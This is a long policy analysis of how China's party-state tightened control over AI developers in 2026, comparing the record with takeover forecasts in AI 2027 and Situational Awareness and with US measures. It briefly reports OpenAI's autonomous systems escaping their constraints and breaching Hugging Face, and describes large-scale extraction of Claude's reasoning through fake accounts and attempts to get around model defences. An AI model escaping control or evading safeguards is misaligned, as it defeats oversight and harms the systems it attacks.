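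The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to users, so ByteDance could still rent chips for that purpose. The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and Congress has not passed a bill that would give the bureau clearer authority. WilmerHale therefore doubts whether the bureau has the power to impose every part of the rule.

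The rule can explain only part of the serious delays reported at Zhipu and Moonshot. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule on 26 November, a week after the rule took effect and almost three months before existing data centres needed a licence. Moonshot could go more than a year between major releases if it loses all its overseas computing, but that may not happen because the bureau will decide applications case by case. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that China's gap with the best American models would probably widen in the near term, but that Chinese developers could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

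American chip controls explain why Beijing wants developers to use Huawei chips, but they don't explain as well why it restricts the developers' staff and models, since those restrictions don't give China more chips.

### The dispute over distillation

American companies and agencies are also trying to stop Chinese developers from training on the answers of American models. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

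In June Anthropic wrote to US senators that Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fake accounts to collect 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, according to The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* (2026). Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), made accusations on a much larger scale. Alibaba's accounts added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Alibaba then allegedly used this reasoning to train three generations of Qwen.

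Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba are hard to compare. The September count includes more than five times as many exchanges as the other but only about a seventh as many accounts, so Anthropic may have counted different operations.

In a joint advisory on 8 September, three American agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese developers of distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also dispute DeepSeek's claimed training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the value of data taken from American models, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). They advise American companies to give suspected distillers weaker or altered answers without telling them. Moonshot denies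 the charge and credits Kimi K3's gains to a new architecture. Distillation and better engineering can both contribute to one model, so the dispute is partly about how much each mattered.

Chan expects these countermeasures to affect Chinese developers sooner than the data-centre rule. Developers use other models' answers mainly in post-training, the stage that refines a base model, and they repeat that stage for every intermediate release. They need the large rented clusters mostly for pretraining, which builds a new flagship model's basic abilities.

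Anthropic also reported that Zhipu first tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, then turned to an older Claude model because Fable's defences were too strong. If so, a leading Chinese developer saw dangerous abilities as something to acquire. If Chinese officials knew about the distillation and allowed it, they too cared more about their companies catching up than about the danger of what the models could do.

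Within two weeks of Anthropic's report, the Cyberspace Administration opened its inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot. The regulator was reportedly worried about data leaving China, which fits the fear of leaks far better than retaliation, and the inquiry wasn't retaliation because it targeted Chinese companies.

### The wish to spread AI

All four explanations have to account for how lightly the Chinese government regulates many uses of AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. That fits Yu's view that the state supplies the infrastructure and leaves companies to compete. ChinaTalk calls openness China's "secret sauce" abroad because publishing weights has won Chinese developers trust and foreign users, though at some cost to their revenue.

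These goals conflict with tighter control. Bloomberg warned that the proposed export licences would probably hamper development as companies train ever larger models. The exemptions in the draft suggest the Commerce Ministry shared this concern. The ministry also promised extra help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed, and support for AI in poorer countries.

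Officials want AI to spread, so they have been strictest where controls slow its adoption least. When they stop a founder from selling his company to Meta, Chinese factories can still use the same chatbots. A ban on open releases would do more harm to adoption, because Chinese developers would lose many of their users.

### Which explanation fits which measure

Fear of leaks explains more of the tightening than any other motive. It fits the travel approvals, the technology ground for exit bans, the Manus order and the clause on sending staff abroad, all of which keep people or secrets in China. It also fits the draft, which would control large models' private training code more tightly than published weights. The main weakness of this explanation is that Chinese models remain accessible online, so foreign competitors could distil them just as Chinese companies allegedly distil American ones.

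Rivalry best explains the guidance on chips and the June 2026 penalties, and it probably strengthened the case for the export list. Akin notes that the list was part of a wider package that month, which included new controls on drones, tunnel-boring machines and dredgers. The ministry may want something to trade in future negotiations, even though it wasn't responding to a particular American rule.

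The party's desire for control is consistent with the rules on chatbots' political answers and with the older golden shares. But the party also wanted control in 2023, so that desire alone can't explain why officials waited until 2026 to require travel approval at private AI firms. It also fits poorly with DeepSeek's funding rounds, in which state-owned companies invested billions of yuan without getting voting rights. The party's power does help explain how officials can run the travel list without publishing it.

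Alarm at what models can do has the least evidence behind it. It explains the draft entries on malicious code and flaw-finding, and perhaps the summer talks about unreleased models. Growing capability also contributes to the fear of leaks, as forecasters could point out, since nobody would guard DeepSeek's engineers if its models were poor. But a technology can be worth guarding because it makes money. The same October draft would ban exports of perovskite solar cell technology outright, while requiring only a licence for the largest general-purpose AI models.

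## Forecasts of a state takeover, checked against the Chinese record

The best-known forecast of a state takeover in China is in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman AI (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). In the story, China's leader nationalises AI research in the middle of 2026, starts merging the work of the leading companies and concentrates computing power at one guarded site. By early December 2026 the real party-state had tightened its control over AI developers in several ways, but there was no public sign of a merger or a national laboratory.

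### What *AI 2027* said about China

The scenario's leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is a fictional stand-in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others. In mid-2026 it is about six months behind the best American developer, mainly because it is short of chips. Party hawks warn the General Secretary that China can no longer ignore the race, and he overcomes his suspicion of software companies and commits fully to AI.

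He first makes the companies share information. Over the next year their best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, where they share algorithms, datasets and computing power. The state creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge data centre, and secure offices and housing for the researchers.

The scenario gives exact shares of computing power. In the table, an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

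| Date in the scenario | China's computing power | How much the state has centralised |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About 12% of the world's AI-relevant total (3 million H100-equivalents) | Almost 50% works for the collective; over 80% of new chips go to the zone |
| End of 2026 | Not given | Over 90% of new chips go to the zone |
| February 2027 | About 5 million H100-equivalents, by implication | 40% is in the zone (2 million H100-equivalents, drawing 2 gigawatts) |
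| August 2027 | 10% of the world's total | Almost all works for DeepCent; more than half is in the zone |

The full text of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a better guide to the zone's computing power than a short summary on the paper's website. The summary puts the zone's share of the world's computing power at 10%, but in the full text China as a whole has 10% to 12%, and the zone has less than half of China's share in early 2027.

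In the forecast, the companies at first share only ideas, because they are busy finishing their own projects. By the end of 2026 they are sharing model weights and dividing tasks among their data centres. The final merger isn't due until mid-2027, so it is too early to call that part wrong, but if the forecast is right, the redirected chips and shared weights should exist by now.

It would be unfair to judge *AI 2027* on every detail. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that on the main points, including government involvement, he and his co-writers tried to describe what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in details that they knew were individually improbable. The choice of Tianwan is one of those details, but nationalisation is a main point.

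AI 2027 also called its forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than its later forecasts. But it based that forecast on trends in computing, algorithms and test scores, which are little help in predicting what a party leader will do.

In February, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. It did not grade the passage on Chinese nationalisation because the grading covered only 2025.

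If political events were delayed at the same rate, an order forecast for 15 months after publication would come after about 23 months, around March 2027, so defenders of the scenario can reasonably ask to wait a few more months. That adjustment is generous, though, because a General Secretary can nationalise a company whether or not its models have hit a target. The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. It assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments acted to delay it.

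### Other forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made a looser prediction in *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party will make extraordinary efforts to compete once it "wakes up to AGI". He thought it could catch up by building more than the United States and stealing American algorithms.

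Aschenbrenner argued that chips made with an older 7-nanometre process would be good enough, though probably more expensive to use. He expected electricity to be a bigger constraint, because the largest training cluster might need 100 gigawatts. China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the whole United States has. He also thought American developers' security was so weak that Chinese spies could easily steal their main technical secrets.

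This prediction is about the scale of China's effort, so seven competing companies with generous state support could fulfil it just as one national laboratory could. Aschenbrenner also wrote "if and when" the party wakes up, so the lack of a crash programme so far doesn't refute him. He allowed that the government might prove incompetent or stifle AI with regulation, but he wouldn't count on it.

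In July 2026, four writers at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published odds on what would happen when a Chinese developer matched Anthropic's Mythos model. *China's Mythos Moment* describes three outcomes, using a fictional Zhipu model as the example.

| Writer | Open release with little interference | Staged release, starting with ministries | State keeps the best version for itself |
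|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |

Three of the four thought the last outcome was the least likely. In that outcome, Zhipu becomes a national champion and its competitors sign over much of their computing power to it. Even this is milder than the merger in *AI 2027*, because the competitors survive as separate companies and the public gets a weakened model.

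Jordan makes the clearest case for expecting competition to last. He thinks Xi learned from the 2020–2022 campaign against internet companies that the state can't be relied on to produce the breakthroughs needed to keep up. He expects tighter regulation, golden shares and minority state investment over the next two years, but not full nationalisation. The National AI Fund's stake in DeepSeek was already public when he wrote, so he gets no credit for predicting it, but the October export proposal fits his forecast well.

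By one measure, the model they were waiting for arrived within weeks, when Zhipu released the open-weight model whose hacking skills an American developer compared to those of Mythos Preview. An American standards agency identified it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee. Nobody has reported that officials tried to stop the release. This shows that strong hacking ability alone was not enough to make Beijing block a model's release. It doesn't settle the writers' question, because a model can match Mythos at one skill without matching it overall.

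### Six signs of a takeover

These forecasts suggest six things to look for. In the table, "partly happened" means a weaker or narrower version exists. "Not observed" means outsiders should be able to see signs of it by now and there don't seem to be any. "Unknowable from outside" means the state could have done it without leaving public evidence.

| Sign | Score, early December 2026 | Degree of control reached |
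|---|---|---|
| Officials control researchers' movement | Partly happened | Approval, for foreign travel by named staff |
| The state makes developers withhold weights | Not observed | None yet; the draft export rules would require approval |
| Leading firms merge | Not observed | None |
| The state pools computing for one project | Not observed | Mild direction, over which chips to buy |
| A security body is in charge | Unknowable from outside | No direction or command on the public record |
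| The state sets research goals | Not observed | Weak direction, when officials urged DeepSeek to use Huawei chips |

The travel restrictions are the closest match to the forecasts, but they are weak evidence of a takeover, because a government that wanted private developers to keep competing would still have reasons to stop their engineers from emigrating. In *AI 2027*, researchers move into secure housing at a state site, but China's actual researchers apparently still live where they like and can change employers within the country.

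Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best evidence on model weights. The company released it as an open-weight model on 17 July, the opening day of a state-backed AI conference in Shanghai. Xi attended the conference for the first time since it began in 2018 and pledged China's commitment to open-source models, according to The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI*. His attendance suggests that *AI 2027* was right about when China's leaders would start paying close attention to AI. *AI 2027* predicted that this attention would lead to secrecy, but so far it has led to a public promise of openness and a proposal to license exports.

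There is little sign of companies merging, and there are more competitors than before. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) lists separate releases from DeepSeek in April, Zhipu in June and August, and Moonshot and Alibaba in July. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on one index in July to ninth by mid-September. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three large companies from other parts of the tech industry, which it compares to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash, are now building their own models.

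Separate products don't rule out the first stage of the scenario, in which companies only exchange ideas. Chinese developers already learn a lot from each other's published weights, and private meetings between their engineers, if an official arranged them, would leave little evidence. Sharing unreleased weights and data centres would be much harder to hide, because shareholders in the listed developers would want to know why their company was helping a competitor.

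### What the state is pooling

*AI 2027* came fairly close on how much computing power China would have. The industry ministry counted 2,180 exaflops of AI computing in June 2026, according to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026). An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second, and an H100 performs about 10^15, so the total equals roughly 2.2 million H100s. The scenario's figure for China was 3 million. The comparison is rough because the ministry may count operations at a different numerical precision and presumably leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

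The scenario's forecast of where that computing power would go was much less accurate. The ministry plans to reach 9,800 exaflops by 2030 and wants some clusters to have as many as 100,000 chips. If those were Huawei 910C chips, each rated in the scenario at 0.4 of an H100, one such cluster would have about a fiftieth of the computing power that the scenario gives the Tianwan zone in February 2027. Companies are also still making their own investments. Alibaba alone has set aside 380 billion yuan for computing and other AI infrastructure.

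The closest real project to pooled computing is a national grid. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) describes a decades-long plan, presented at the Shanghai conference, to connect the country's computing resources so that customers can use them as easily as electricity. ChinaTechNews' *How China Is Building an 'Intelligent Internet,' Writing Global AI Rules* (2026) reports that three agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration, issued a related plan in late November to improve networks within and between computing centres.

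Such a grid, once built, might make a takeover easier, because whoever schedules the work on it could favour one developer. But it is meant to serve many users, while the General Secretary in *AI 2027* takes chips away from nearly everyone except DeepCent. The grid is also still mostly a plan. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American observers often mistake China's ambitions for achievements.

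The state has gone further in centralising data. On 20 October it launched the state-owned National Data Group at a ceremony attended by Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang. iXBT, a Russian technology site, reports that the company will combine data from different industries and regions for uses including AI, but has not announced specific projects or terms of access. Data could eventually become another valuable resource that officials can grant or refuse, but the company does not run any laboratories.

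### Who sets the goals

On a visit to a Beijing technology park in February 2026, Xi talked about AI in terms that would suit a national project, saying China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. But the leadership puts practical uses in factories, hospitals and schools ahead of AGI, according to a New York Times report summarised by Enikos, a Greek news site.

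DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, puts AGI first. The company seems to have chosen that goal itself, since officials would probably have picked one closer to their own. They may still be happy to let him try, because factories and hospitals could use whatever he builds.

Officials can also influence research without giving instructions. The city government offers companies in the park free computing worth tens of millions of dollars, and a start-up that depends on this offer has a good reason to work on things the city likes. This influence is probably weaker at a company like DeepSeek, which has billions of dollars from investors.

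It is harder to tell from public evidence who is in charge. The State Council, economic ministries and the Cyberspace Administration are behind the published measures, and none of them is a military or intelligence service. But nobody outside the system seems to know which agency makes the final decision on the travel list, or what people linked to a military cyber unit discussed at Zhipu's offices. If a security agency chose which engineers could travel and left other agencies to announce the rules, its role would be harder to notice than if it openly ran DeepSeek.

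### Party authority or managed pluralism

The chairmen of the House committees believe that China's AI developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". They point to state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, which help developers keep selling at a loss. They also cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". A formal takeover would put off foreign customers, and it would be unnecessary if companies already do what the party wants.

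The strongest evidence for this view is how much the party can achieve without a written order. Companies reportedly enforce a travel list that has no published legal basis. According to ChinaTalk's Aqib, developers are in regular informal contact with regulators and would probably seek approval before releasing an unusually dangerous model, for fear of a crackdown. People in the industry remember the crackdowns on Ant and Didi. A company that anticipates officials' wishes this well would look independent from outside, because officials would never need to overrule it.

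The chairmen's evidence about money is weaker. State-linked investors own about 5% of DeepSeek and have almost no votes, and a government that wanted several strong companies to compete would also subsidize them. The chairmen also have to explain why Zhipu released a model with such strong hacking skills. Either officials gave Zhipu permission to release capabilities that the security services might have wanted to keep, or Zhipu didn't ask and was less afraid of them than the chairmen suggest.

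Yu uses the term "managed pluralism" for a system in which the state sets the conditions and companies compete within them. Since 2022 a national project called East Data, West Computing has encouraged data centres to move to western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap. Provinces and cities also compete with each other to attract talent and invest in favoured industries. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also describes developers competing on several kinds of progress at once, in response to both shortages and Beijing's priorities.

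The best evidence for managed pluralism is that developers have kept making choices that a central planner probably wouldn't. Several build very similar models at the same time, with scarce chips, and new companies keep joining them. DeepSeek reportedly turned investors away and gave almost no votes to the state-owned companies that did invest. The weakness of the idea is that "managed" can cover almost any amount of interference. If officials merged two developers tomorrow, someone could still call the remaining five a managed plurality.

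The two sides agree on most of the facts. They disagree about what would happen if a developer refused something the party badly wanted, and no public case settles the question. Yu's account better describes late 2026, because officials leave companies a wide choice of models, investors and research aims. The chairmen's account is a useful warning about how quickly that could change. But having the power to take over a company is different from having done so. Many governments can requisition private factories in a war, and few people would say those governments already run the factories.

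### What a secret programme would look like

An obvious problem with the low scores is that a well-hidden programme would look much like no programme at all. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk gave the secret outcome 45% partly for this reason, and added that outsiders wouldn't find out. She points to China's nuclear and satellite programme, which was highly classified in its early years. Some of its researchers could not talk about their work until decades later. Under Mao, the state also built secret cities in remote western regions to hide its defence industry.

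A frontier model would be easier to conceal than a mine or a factory. Satellite images can show a data centre but not which chips are inside or how heavily they are used. Nobody has a reliable estimate of China's total AI computing power. With so many companies training models, officials could hide one more training run in an ordinary commercial building.

The people would be harder to hide. China has few star AI researchers, they know one another, and many have studied or worked abroad. Zhang thinks the state would be wary of giving them secret work but would have little alternative. She therefore imagines officials partly absorbing an existing company like Zhipu, with vetted staff working for the government behind a normal public business.

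The lack of news is weaker evidence against a secret programme than against a merger of all the leading developers, which would involve thousands of employees and several listed companies. Suppose a secret programme would have had a one-in-five chance of becoming public by now. Someone who had put the odds of such a programme at 45% should lower them to about 40%, and someone who had started at 15% should go down to about 12%. If a merger would have had a four-in-five chance of becoming public, the same starting odds should fall to about 14% and 3%. These leak rates are guesses, but any reasonable choice would still show a difference between the two cases.

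The lack of public evidence is therefore good evidence against the merger in *AI 2027* but poor evidence against a small classified project. It isn't evidence for such a project either, because people who take missing evidence as proof of good concealment have no way to discover that they are wrong. Qian describes a similar worry among Americans that China has a secret advantage that tests of its models miss, even though those tests have consistently put China behind.

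### What should change a reader's mind

Chip deliveries would be the most useful thing to watch. In *AI 2027*, over 80% of new chips go to one site, and a real programme of that size would leave other developers short of chips. If Zhipu or MiniMax told shareholders that officials had diverted its chips to a competitor, that would be enough to raise the score for pooled computing and to rate the degree of control as at least "direction". Delays alone wouldn't be enough, because American export rules already cause them.

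Changes in researchers' behaviour could reveal a smaller project. One well-known engineer who stops publishing may have joined a secretive start-up. But if a dozen such engineers at different companies stopped within a few months, and none turned up at a competitor, a state programme would be a good explanation.

Other evidence would favour managed pluralism, such as a developer refusing a ministry's request without penalty, or officials routinely letting researchers on the travel list attend conferences. An automatic licence for an open release of one of Alibaba's planned giant models would also support it, as would a DeepSeek prospectus that gave the National AI Fund no special rights.

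The arrangement would face its hardest test if someone used a Chinese open-weight model to attack China. In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. Public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee say the hackers used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. China's state-owned companies have notoriously poor cybersecurity, according to ChinaTalk, and could be among the first victims of attacks using a stronger model. If Beijing responded to an attack on China by fixing the flaws and licensing later releases, Jordan's forecast would look very accurate. If it put the Ministry of State Security in charge of the next model before anyone else could use it, *AI 2027* would have been wrong mainly about the date.

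## What the Chinese case can show about the United States

In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He presents this as a description of what will happen, whether or not anyone likes it. So far, China's record is weak evidence for or against his prediction. The party-state has tightened its control over AI developers without taking them over, so both his supporters and his critics could cite it.

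### What forecasters expect in Washington

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to react late, then very fast, as it did to Covid in March 2020. He thinks it will become alarmed around 2026 or 2027, after AI systems do something frightening, such as hacking critical systems on their own or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The discovery of Chinese spies inside American developers could have the same effect. Congress would then spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, the leading developers would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

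He doesn't think this requires nationalisation. The developers could work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with the big cloud companies. But the researchers would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". This would be a takeover even if the companies stayed privately owned, because the government would have the final say over research, staff and users.

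*AI 2027* describes a slower process in Washington. The table follows the AI Futures Project's account of OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading American developer.

| Date in the scenario | What Washington does |
|---|---|
| Late 2026 | The Pentagon buys more cyber, data-analysis and research work directly from OpenBrain |
| February 2027 | The president puts off nationalisation and adds security requirements to the contract; after China steals a model, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team |
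| May 2027 | Everyone working on OpenBrain's models must get a security clearance within two months |
| August 2027 | The government wiretaps employees and plans how it could seize competitors' data centres for OpenBrain |

The seizure plan relies on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The seizure would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, but in August it is still only a contingency plan.

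*AI 2027* does not predict that the United States will copy China. In the scenario, Beijing nationalises AI research in mid-2026, while the American president still rejects the idea in February 2027. His advisers tell him that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". By August the government has a lot of influence over who works at OpenBrain, but the company still runs its own research.

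Evidence from China is relevant to these predictions only because it tests a broader claim, that security agencies in any leading country will take over its AI developers once AI seems decisive for national power. This claim is called the general forecast below.

### Why tightening in China proves so little

In 1975 the political scientist Harry Eckstein argued that one well-chosen case can test a theory. A most-likely case is one where the theory should hold if it holds anywhere. If it fails there, the reasoning goes, it will fail everywhere. Levy, in *Case Studies*, calls this the "inverse Sinatra inference."

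Levy's example is Graham Allison's 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis. If a government ever acts like a single rational decision-maker, it should do so in such a crisis. Much of Allison's evidence instead fitted rival models, in which organisations follow their routines and officials bargain. This was stronger evidence against the rational model than the same finding about routine budgeting would have been.

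If the general forecast holds anywhere, it should probably hold in China. No court there can reliably stop the party leadership, no opposition can win control of the legislature, and companies are used to acting on officials' hints. Most people would therefore expect China to tighten control even if the general forecast were false. A continued lack of a takeover would be more surprising, so it would be stronger evidence against the forecast than tightening is for it.

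Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a rough estimate of how much the Chinese case supports the general forecast. Suppose a reader is 50% confident in the forecast at first. She guesses that the chance of China tightening control over its developers is 0.9 if the forecast is right and 0.8 if it is wrong, since the party would want to guard valuable technology anyway. Her confidence then rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

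The other rows in the table work the same way, each starting again from 50%. All the probabilities are illustrative guesses.

| Observation | Probability if the forecast is right | Probability if it is wrong | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| China tightens control over developers | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| No Chinese takeover by December 2026 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 45% |
| Chinese takeover by the end of 2028 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 64% |
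| No Chinese takeover by the end of 2028 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 17% |
| Washington requires security clearances at leading developers by the end of 2027 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% |

The first two rows describe the record so far. If the reader treats them as separate pieces of evidence, they nearly cancel out and leave her estimate at about 48%. She would then have learned almost nothing from two years of Chinese policy, mainly because the forecasters' deadlines are still some way off.

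The next two rows show the asymmetry that Levy describes. A Chinese takeover would raise her confidence by 14 points, but reaching the end of 2028 without one would lower it by 33. An American clearance rule would raise her confidence more than anything China could do. Such a rule would be hard to impose in the United States, and the government would have little reason to try unless it already saw AI developers as defence projects.

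China may not be such a good test. The party can already question a founder, keep him in the country and hold up his product, so it has less need to run his company. Chinese developers also trail the best American ones, so their models may not yet have alarmed Beijing enough to prompt a takeover. If these points lower the chance of a Chinese takeover by 2028 under the general forecast from 0.9 to 0.7, the absence of one would leave the reader about 38% confident in that forecast, rather than 17%.

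Levy adds that a single case can settle much only if the theory makes fairly precise predictions and researchers can measure the outcome well. Neither condition is fully met here. The forecast of "some form of government AGI project" is loose enough that a supporter could count a large Pentagon contract as one. Outsiders could also miss a small secret programme in China.

Methodologists also disagree about where the approach applies. Rohlfing reports that Beach and Pedersen argue that most-likely cases make no sense in process tracing, which follows how a cause produces its effect step by step. Their objection matters less when testing whether a takeover happens at all, but it is a good reason not to use the same argument to explain why Chinese officials act as they do.

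### The two governments' methods compared

| Method | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' movement | Named AI staff need approval to go abroad | No known travel list for private AI staff |
| Government equity | State-linked investors own about 5% of DeepSeek | The government took about 10% of Intel in 2025 |
| Foreign access to models | Draft export licences, with online access left free | A ban on foreign users of two models in June 2026, partly lifted by July |
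| Military suppliers | Tenders for DeepSeek and Qwen; no known refusal by a developer | Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's terms and is losing its contracts |
| Security official in charge | None known | The intelligence director has chaired a task force since October 2026 |

The governments differ most over researchers' movement. Chinese officials worry about their own people leaving, while American officials seem to worry mainly about foreigners getting in. People with American security clearances generally have to report private trips abroad in advance, but working at an AI company does not by itself require a clearance.

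The US government also holds equity in companies, but on different terms. In August 2025 it converted about $8.9 billion in grants into a stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel. This is about twice the stake that Chinese state-linked investors hold in DeepSeek, but Washington took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It got more control over US Steel two months earlier, when it approved the company's sale to a Japanese buyer in return for a golden share that lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters.

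Neither company trains leading AI models, but the US Steel deal shows that an American president can obtain a veto over decisions at a private company when the company needs his permission. An AI developer that needed federal land, power or an export licence could be in a similar position.

### The June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered some of Anthropic's employees, according to a column in Daily Sabah. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, only a few days after Fable's public release.

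The Trump administration was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse American AI. By 8 July it had lifted the controls on Fable, Anthropic's model for the general public, after the company added new safeguards. The Straits Times reported that Mythos, the cybersecurity model, was still available only to "trusted" American organisations.

No published Chinese measure has cut off access to a finished model so abruptly, and even the draft export rules would not restrict online access. In this respect the United States went further than China, and acted months earlier.

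Deciding who may use a developer's models is one of the three parts of a takeover, and the US government did that for Mythos for several weeks. It also decided, based on nationality, which Anthropic employees could work with the company's own models. But nobody has reported that the government used the order to decide what Anthropic researched or whom it hired, and the order applied to Fable for less than a month.

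The episode also weakens the assumption that American law makes sudden control difficult. Officials used existing export-control powers, and Anthropic had to comply at once. The order is better evidence about stopping a product than about directing research, which probably faces much higher barriers in the United States.

Washington was also working on routine checks. In early June Trump signed an executive order that made possible up to 30 days of federal review before a frontier model's release. China's filing process also takes place before a public launch, but its testers mostly examine a chatbot's answers. Security concerns prompted the American order, and officials have reportedly moved to classify the testing procedures.

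### The developer that said no

China has no publicly known case of a developer refusing military work, but the United States does. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude on classified networks but resisted demands to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain security risk", a label that discourages others from using its products for defence work.

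Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, reportedly to make Anthropic hand over its technology on the Pentagon's terms. He was threatening direction, and possibly command. If he had successfully carried out the threat, it would have been the best evidence anywhere for the general forecast.

The Pentagon has instead been moving its business from Anthropic to other suppliers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon was reducing its Anthropic contracts to zero by the end of the year, while other federal agencies continued to use the company without trouble. A government about to commandeer Claude would be unlikely to stop buying it.

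This resembles how the Chinese army punishes cybersecurity suppliers, by barring them from tenders. Unlike those suppliers, Anthropic refused openly and sued the government. It could do both only because it expected its business to survive.

### An intelligence chief with an AI task force

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his AI czar and put him in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), the other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's research chief. Supporters of the takeover forecast can fairly point out that no Chinese security chief is publicly known to hold a comparable job.

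But the force has very little power. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, says it has no statutory authority. It will not operate as an AI laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, and its main task is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do. The report is due around 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement.

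Its charter also warns against overregulation, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI. He wants the government to promote the AI industry and its safety together, as it once did with aviation, which is very different from moving researchers to a guarded site.

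Trump had said he would model the AI force on the Space Force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). Congress created the Space Force as a military branch with its own budget and troops, whereas the AI force initially consisted of four officials who already had other jobs.

Other offices are responsible for much of AI security. Under a presidential memorandum, the national security adviser reviews the joint AI security strategy, and the White House budget office helps write the rules for using AI on classified and military systems, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Clayton would have to take over some of this work from his colleagues before he could run anything like Aschenbrenner's project.

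The main addition since October is a Justice Department task force, announced on 5 November. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it is meant to work with Clayton and to protect American AI from foreign states, international criminals and fraudsters. Prosecuting people who steal from or misuse AI companies is normal police work. It could bring investigators into closer contact with the developers, but it does not give investigators control over research.

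Washington has also had something like the frightening demonstration that Aschenbrenner expected. In July 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems escaped their constraints and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models, and other incidents followed. By early October the government had responded with Clayton's task force and a voluntary accord with the companies. This response counts somewhat against the forecast, although a breach of Hugging Face is less frightening than an attack on a power grid would be.

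Aschenbrenner could reasonably reply that he predicted a clumsy start. After Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in a 1939 letter, officials set up an advisory committee that achieved little. Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. A weak task force in 2026 is compatible with a large project in 2028, but it is also what one would expect if no project were coming, so it is hardly evidence for either.

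### Where the comparison breaks down

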